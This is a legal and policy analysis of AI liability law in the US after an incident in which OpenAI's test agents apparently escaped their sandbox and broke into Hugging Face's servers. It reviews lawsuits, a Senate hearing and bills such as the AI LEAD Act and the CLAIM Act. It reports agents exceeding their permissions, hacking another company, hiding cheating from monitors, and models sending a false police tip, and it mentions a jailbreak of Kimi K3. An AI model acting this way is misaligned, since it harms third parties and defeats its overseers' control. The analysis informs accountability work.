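Product liability fits the case badly, because it covers things a business sells or distributes, and OpenAI was still testing the models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called "even more capable". Even if customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was running these copies itself, with weaker safeguards than it would give the public. The EU's new product liability rules would not have helped either, because they exclude models that have not reached the market and do not allow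 companies to claim.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities looks more promising. The usual objections about sellers and common use do not apply when a developer tests hacking agents on its own computers, which very few firms do, so Weil's proposal is stronger for such testing than for models on general release. But the American Law Institute's current version of the rule covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face would again get no compensation.

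A worse accident would in some respects fit existing law more easily. If the agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died, the families could sue for negligence, and death is clearly a kind of damage the law recognises. But if the agents had frozen a payment system for a week, most of the businesses that lost money would be in Hugging Face's position, with far larger losses. The gap is therefore widest for near misses and financial catastrophes.

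### The lawsuits

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not a target of the breach, filed the first suit over it, against OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST asked for no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the breach serious and the suit "completely without merit".

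LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue over an unlawful business practice if it has lost money or property as a result. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. This theory has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association.

The unlawful practice LASST alleges is a violation of California's hacking law. That law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's system to be accessed, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST therefore has to show that OpenAI's staff knowingly caused the access, but not that they entered Hugging Face's servers themselves. The complaint alleges that employees or officers caused it "either with actual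 knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

LASST also cites AB 316, which bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI will probably answer that it is arguing instead that no human knew. That answer seems right, because AB 316 doesn't remove LASST's burden of proving its case. The suit may depend on what OpenAI's records show about the two days between the escape and the break-in. If staff saw that the agents had escaped and let them continue, LASST would hardly need AB 316.

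Broader suits followed in November. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX and asked the court to halt the development of advanced AI (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its failures to contain its models (Slashdot, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026). As a public official, he does not need to show a loss of his own. No court is known to have ruled in any of these cases.

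### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The day after LASST sued, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the hearing, but Altman declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

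Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it," which, taken literally, is strict liability. But he also spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. He and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy were preparing a bill on the subject. His examples of harm were an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank, and existing negligence law is far more useful to the patients than to the bank's customers.

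Ohm defended the common law, which judges build case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thought plaintiffs could hold developers accountable through state negligence and product liability claims, and that the Federal Trade Commission could do so through its power to police unfair and deceptive business practices. But he still wanted new statutes, and told Liu that without them there would be "a lot of confusing case law". Garcia's settlement supports him on this, because it left the main questions about chatbots open.

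Ohm asked Congress to make developers strictly liable when AI agents cause serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would cover most catastrophes without requiring proof of intent or carelessness, though it would not cover Hugging Face unless Congress counted the platform as critical infrastructure. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if an agent commits a cyberattack. Because the act already allows civil suits, this would achieve little unless Congress also dropped the human intent requirement for such cases.

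The Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried more about falling behind China. Democrats concentrated on compulsory safety standards, and Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed out that companies may never report many incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Under Weil's scheme, courts would make a developer pay for the catastrophe each warning shot might have become. No court has done so, and the compensation Hugging Face could hope for would be trivial to OpenAI. A $5 million clean-up bill, for instance, would be less than a ten-thousandth of the $60 billion OpenAI had already raised from investors when it bought its AI insurance.

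Weil warned in October that an AI agent might commit acts for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Hugging Face case supports his warning about criminal liability, and possibly about compensation too. The warning would not hold in every case, because a developer that carelessly let an agent kill someone could still owe damages for negligence.

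### The administration's preference for existing law

President Donald Trump's administration opposed new safety rules and argued that liability would work better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Former White House AI adviser David Sacks also preferred existing liability law to new regulation. Trump also said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of control, according to Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

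On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened consequences for delay but did not say what they would be.

There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a developer that fears a large verdict has reason to take precautions no regulator has thought of, but it works only if courts can hold developers liable. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models to prevent harm, or whether users share that responsibility.

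Hugging Face still has no clear claim for its losses from the breach, even though the case should be an easy test of the policy. OpenAI was both developer and user, so no one else shared the blame, and it admitted what its agents had done. Bessent's statement describes strict liability for everything a model does, which existing law does not provide. Congress or the state legislatures would have to create it through a new rule of the kind the administration said was unnecessary.

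In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order does not close the gap, because it cannot change the requirement that prosecutors prove intent. It suits cases such as a criminal sending an agent to rob a bank, where the necessary intent is present. The Federal Trade Commission is better suited to cases like OpenAI's because it can act against an unfair practice without proving intent. For a first violation, however, it can usually order a company to change its conduct but not fine it.

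The task force's demand for immediate disclosure is similarly weak because a White House warning does not create a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a break-in that involves no deception and hurts nobody usually does not count. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating, and deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring can count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach may therefore depend more on the agents' deception than on the 17,000 actions they took on another company's systems.

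## Liability bills in the US Congress, June 2025 to December 2026

Congress could create the claim that Hugging Face lacks, or take away claims that victims already have under state law. Between June 2025 and October 2026, members of both parties proposed bills to do one or the other. None is known to have passed the House or the Senate.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) on 12 June 2025. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests, limits and safeguards, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The developer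 could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known failures.

The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer that discovered a serious new kind of failure would have 30 days to update its documents. If it made the discovery on 1 March and a patient died on 20 March, it would keep its immunity. If a patient died on 10 April and the developer still had not updated the documents, the family could sue, but they would have to show that the missing update caused the death, usually by proving that the doctor would have read the update and acted differently.

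Lummis argued that professionals have a duty to understand their tools and need clear information to do so. American law already treats prescription drugs somewhat similarly, because a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But in many states a patient can still sue over a badly designed drug, whereas the RISE Act would also have protected AI developers from claims over careless design.

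That could matter in a catastrophe if many professionals relied on the same model. Suppose 5,000 doctors follow a model's wrong advice on the dose of a common medicine, and 10,000 patients are injured, with losses of $200,000 each, or $2 billion in total. The developer was careless but not reckless and met the documentation requirements, so it owes nothing. The doctors owe compensation only if they were careless to trust the model. If they were not, the patients get nothing. The developer, the only company that could have corrected the model, would have had no financial reason to look harder for the flaw.

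The bill would have applied only when professionals used AI to serve clients. It would not have affected liability for most of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers, such as someone making a virus with a chatbot's help or an AI agent escaping from a test.

### The AI LEAD Act: AI as a product

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2937, a bill with nearly the opposite aim. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but should not be able to sue the maker of an AI product, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Both senators spoke mainly about children and chatbots, but their bill is much broader.

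The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* classifies AI systems as products, which would settle the question that Judge Conway had to work out for Character.AI. An injured person could win in any of four ways, by proving that:

- the developer was careless in designing the system;
- it was careless in its instructions or warnings;
- the system did not do what the developer had expressly promised;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

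The fourth is strict liability, worded much like the 1965 rule on defective products. Someone who sues over careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the bill does not expressly require this for strict liability. Most plaintiffs would therefore rely on strict liability, and judges would have to decide what makes an AI model "defective" when no safer design is available.

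Several other provisions would help victims of a catastrophe. The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could hardly argue that a surprising ability was not part of its product. In a design case, the jury could infer a defect from the accident alone if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. If patients died after an AI agent wiped a hospital's servers, their families could probably use this rule. The bill also expressly covers foreseeable misuse, so the victims of a virus made with a chatbot's instructions could cite the developer's own warnings that someone might try to make one.

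The bill also covers financial injury, which negligence law often does not compensate. If an AI agent froze a payment system for a week, a self-employed decorator could sue for her lost income, but a company might not be able to. The bill describes developers as liable for harm to a "business or consumer", but lets only individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue. Read literally, this prevents Hugging Face and most hospitals from suing. It looks like a drafting mistake, which Congress could correct by adding one word.

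Hugging Face would have another obstacle, because the rules on design and strict liability concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution". Like existing product liability law, the bill therefore suits a released model much better than one that escapes during a test.

#### Deployers and open models

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it. If the developer was insolvent or a court could not reach it, victims could also claim from the deployer everything the developer would have owed. The deployer could then seek the money from the developer, though this right would be worth little if the developer was bankrupt.

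Suppose a small contractor runs hospital software on a start-up's model, and a defect in the model kills 40 patients. If the start-up fails, the contractor could owe the full damages without having done anything wrong. It probably could not pay, so many families would still go uncompensated. The bill does not require insurance, but the rule might do more good before an accident, because it would give businesses a reason to avoid developers with little money or insurance.

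The bill treats a change as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers of open-weight models know that some people will train the safeguards out, so they could hardly blame the resulting harm on an unexpected modification. Foreign developers could not offer their systems in the United States without naming an agent there to receive legal papers. That would make them easier to sue, but it would not stop anyone from copying weights already online.

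The bill would bar developers from using contracts or terms of service to waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. After an epidemic, that period might not begin until investigators found out that AI had been involved. In their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, sponsors Durbin and Hawley add that the law would apply to any suit begun after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

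The AI LEAD Act's main weakness is its breadth. Its definition of AI includes almost any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to support decisions, so a two-person company selling a scheduling app would face the same strict liability as OpenAI. The scientists' 2023 proposal was meant to spare small and predictable systems, and a limit based on computing power or revenue, like those in the state laws, would have spared them.

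### Blackburn's draft of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. A summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), describes liability rules that closely resemble the AI LEAD Act's. Developers could be sued for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, and the harms covered again include financial injury. If both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from either.

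Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law, which would end the argument over whether that section protects chatbots. Developers of advanced AI would be fined at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part in federal safety evaluations. The draft would also restrict minors' use of chatbots, change copyright law and make data centres pay for power lines.

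A package like this can attract supporters who care about different parts, but each part also brings opponents. A company that could accept strict liability might still fight the copyright provisions, under which training on copyrighted works would not count as fair use. Two days after the release, Barnes & Thornburg reported that Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft.

### How Congress could remove liability without mentioning it

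The RISE Act would have explicitly overridden state claims. Congress can also override them without mentioning lawsuits, because tort law is state law. A jury that finds a company careless applies the state's rule about how the company should have behaved. If Congress overrides state rules on a subject, the company can argue that the override also applies to the jury's verdict.

Charles and Donna Riegel lost their case because of this argument. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles's artery during a heart procedure, and the couple sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. Federal law barred states from setting any safety "requirement" for medical devices that differed from the federal ones. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that duties under negligence and strict liability law were requirements too. Federal regulators had approved the catheter, so the Riegels' claims failed.

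A law that barred states from imposing requirements on the development of AI models could have the same effect. The families of people killed by an AI agent would say that the developer should have trained or tested it differently. The developer would reply that a duty to do so was a state requirement on development, which Congress had forbidden.

#### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts tried to avoid that result in their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not override state laws on the use or deployment of AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*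 says the draft would also preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims.

The draft would replace the state laws with a stronger federal version. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits. Federally licensed private organisations would assess whether each company had reduced its catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation lasted, whereas California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but victims would still have to rely on state tort law for compensation.

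A clause preserving that law may not be enough to protect it. In 1992 Alexis Geier drove into a tree in a Honda that had no driver's airbag. Under federal law, meeting the government's car safety standards did not excuse a manufacturer from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim in 2000, by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have conflicted with that policy.

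A developer could make a similar argument under the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Suppose a licensed organisation finds that the developer has reduced the risk of chemical weapons to an acceptable level, and the model then helps someone make a nerve agent. If the victims' families sued, arguing that a careful company would have done more, the developer could reply that Congress left that judgement to the licensed organisation. The families would probably have the better argument, because the assessment looks like a minimum standard rather than a deliberate choice among designs, but the developer would have a reason to litigate the point for years.

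The draft would also prevent some improvements to liability law. A state could not pass a new version of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care before and during training, because that duty regulates development. A law like Rhode Island's proposed S 358, which would have made developers liable for what their models do after release, might still be allowed, because it could count as regulating deployment. Judges could still develop the common law, but Weil's doubts about relying on them would matter more while state legislatures could not act.

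Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. He was right that states would no longer be able to set stricter rules for AI development than the federal ones, although the federal rules for large developers would in some respects be stricter than California's.

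Some in Trahan's party and in the industry also opposed the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to pass the House or even leave committee. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

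#### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September 2026, a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

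"Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, under which victims can sue. If only the Commerce Department can enforce the duty, the department could punish the company after a disaster, but the victims could not sue under the federal law unless Congress gave them that right.

Victims would then rely on state law, and the effect of the override would depend on its wording. If it preserved common-law claims, the federal duty could help victims prove negligence. If it overrode all state "requirements", a developer could break the federal duty, cause hundreds of deaths and owe the families nothing. This wording, which might be a single sentence in a long bill, matters more to victims than the duty of care itself.

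### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The summer's break-ins led to two proposals specifically about AI agents. On 1 October 2026, the day after the Senate hearing on the break-ins, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill.

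The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose requirement of human intent is the main obstacle to using it against OpenAI. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its main terms:

- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
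- **Operators** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **The US Attorney General and state attorneys general** could bring cases against both.

Under the rule for developers, Hugging Face would no longer have to prove that a human wanted OpenAI's agents to enter its servers. OpenAI knew that the agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it, so Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable. Hugging Face would also avoid the limits that negligence law puts on financial claims.

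It would probably come too late for Hugging Face itself. The US Constitution forbids punishing anyone under a criminal law passed after the act, and courts presume that new civil liability does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says it does. The AI LEAD Act would explicitly apply to past conduct, but its rules fit the Hugging Face case less well.

#### Carelessness or recklessness?

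Descriptions of the standard for developers differ. Roll Call reported that the bill would make AI firms liable for "reckless design", while Stanciuc described liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. The difference could decide a case in which a developer sincerely believed that its sandbox was secure, but any competent security engineer would have noticed the flaw. That developer would be careless but not reckless, because recklessness requires knowing about the danger and ignoring it.

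Murphy said that executives might go to prison if their products caused damage. The lower standard would be unusual in a law that can send people to prison, but it has precedents. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a person who carelessly releases pollution into a river can be jailed for up to a year. Congress could also impose civil liability for carelessness and reserve prison for recklessness, which would compensate victims without threatening engineers with jail for an honest mistake.

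The bill covers only hacking. If a criminal used an agent to enter a water company's control network, victims could ask whether the agent's developer had taken reasonable precautions. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the senators that an AI model had already guided an attacker into such a network, where the attacker tried more than 2,800 times to log in. But the bill would not help the victims of an engineered biological virus. It would also be harder to apply to an agent that had a hospital's permission to be on its servers.

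For open-weight models, the outcome would depend on whether a safeguard that anyone can remove counts as reasonable. The British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and got it to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If courts held that such safeguards were not enough, the bill could stop American developers from releasing the weights of models that are good at hacking.

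### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October, Trahan released her own draft bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc reported that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

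Trahan's rule is strict liability, which goes further than the Hawley–Murphy bill. For example, a developer might test its agents in the best sandbox anyone knows how to build, and an agent might still escape through a flaw no expert had suspected and shut down a hospital. Under Hawley and Murphy's rule, the developer would not be liable because its safeguards were reasonable, but under Trahan's, the patients' families could still recover damages.

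Treating third parties differently from users makes sense because a business that uses an agent can test it, limit what it controls or negotiate a better contract, while a patient in a hospital that an agent attacks from outside can do none of these things. Because the draft focuses on misconduct by agents, people who fall ill from a virus might find it harder to bring a claim under it if a chatbot only explained how to make the virus.

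Trahan's draft comes closest to the strict liability that Weil wanted. But strict liability alone does not ensure that a developer can pay, so Weil had also proposed punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Three weeks after the draft appeared, Weil called for three legal changes to hold companies liable both for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

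The table compares the five proposals that deal directly with liability.

| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn's draft | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is liable** | Professionals who use AI; developers only if they lose immunity | Developers, and some deployers | Developers, and some deployers | Developers and operators of agents | Developers |
| **Standard for developers** | Immune unless reckless or dishonest, or if disclosure is inadequate | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability for defects | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability | Unreasonable safeguards (recklessness in some accounts) | Strict liability |
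| **Harms covered** | Errors in professional services | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological | The same | Hacking | Harm that agents cause to third parties |
| **Who may sue** | Clients, but normally not the developer | Individuals; federal and state attorneys general | People harmed; public authorities | Victims; federal and state attorneys general | Third parties |
| **Effect on state law** | Overrides claims covered by the immunity | Overrides only conflicting law; states may go further | Keeps common law; overrides some AI laws | Amends federal hacking law; gives states a role in enforcing it | Unclear |
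| **Latest known status** | In committee since June 2025 | In committee since September 2025 | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Announced October 2026 | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

### What the companies wanted

AI companies generally told Congress that they supported federal safety rules. OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the weeks before the September hearing, and that it wanted legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", Roll Call reported. Its statement did not endorse Hawley's plan to make developers pay. In Illinois, OpenAI had supported both a bill that would have shielded developers from liability and one that required audits and left liability unchanged.

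On 29 September, the day before the hearing, AI executives signed a statement of safety values at the White House. They accepted that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and listed controls and audits that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". The statement gives victims no right to sue, but a plaintiff could use it against a signatory that skipped the listed precautions, just as they could use a company's own safety policy.

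The companies disagreed about open models. More than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent, according to 葉. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open models help defenders more than attackers. Stricter liability would hurt developers of open models most. Anthropic would find it easier to comply because it sells access to models on servers it controls.

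#### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the federal government act against an advanced model only in response to an imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The threshold was 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused the company of deciding how many deaths were acceptable.

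That criticism confuses officials' power to block a model, which the threshold governs, with the developer's liability for harm. If a model caused 40 deaths, the victims' families could still sue under state law unless the bill overrode that law. Illinois's failed SB 3444, by contrast, would have ended a careless developer's liability once the harm passed a threshold. SB 53 uses almost the same figures as Anthropic to define the risks that companies must plan for.

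The critics' argument about timing is stronger. Officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent before they could act, and the Hugging Face agents took only two days to get from their sandbox into another company's servers. Harm below the threshold would be left mainly to the courts. A high bar for government action therefore makes liability more important, and a law that set such a bar and also broadly overrode state law would leave very little to restrain a careless developer.

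### After the November elections

All these proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Two of the main sponsors, Lummis and Durbin, did not run for another term. Hawley remains in the Senate and can reintroduce both of his liability bills, though he will need a new partner for the AI LEAD Act.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections improves the prospects of their October proposals. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a broad plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These two proposals are the best available guide to what Democrats may pursue in January. Trahan's June draft may have less chance in its original form, because leading Democrats on AI had already rejected it.

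Democrats cannot pass a liability law alone, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Republican senators at the September hearing mostly stressed competition with China, so Hawley may not win many other Republican votes.

Liability may still be easier to agree on than licensing or compulsory testing. Trump's officials have argued that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, and Hawley's bills would turn that principle into law. The same officials have said that existing law is enough, but that will be much harder to defend if courts reject the claims arising from the summer's break-ins.
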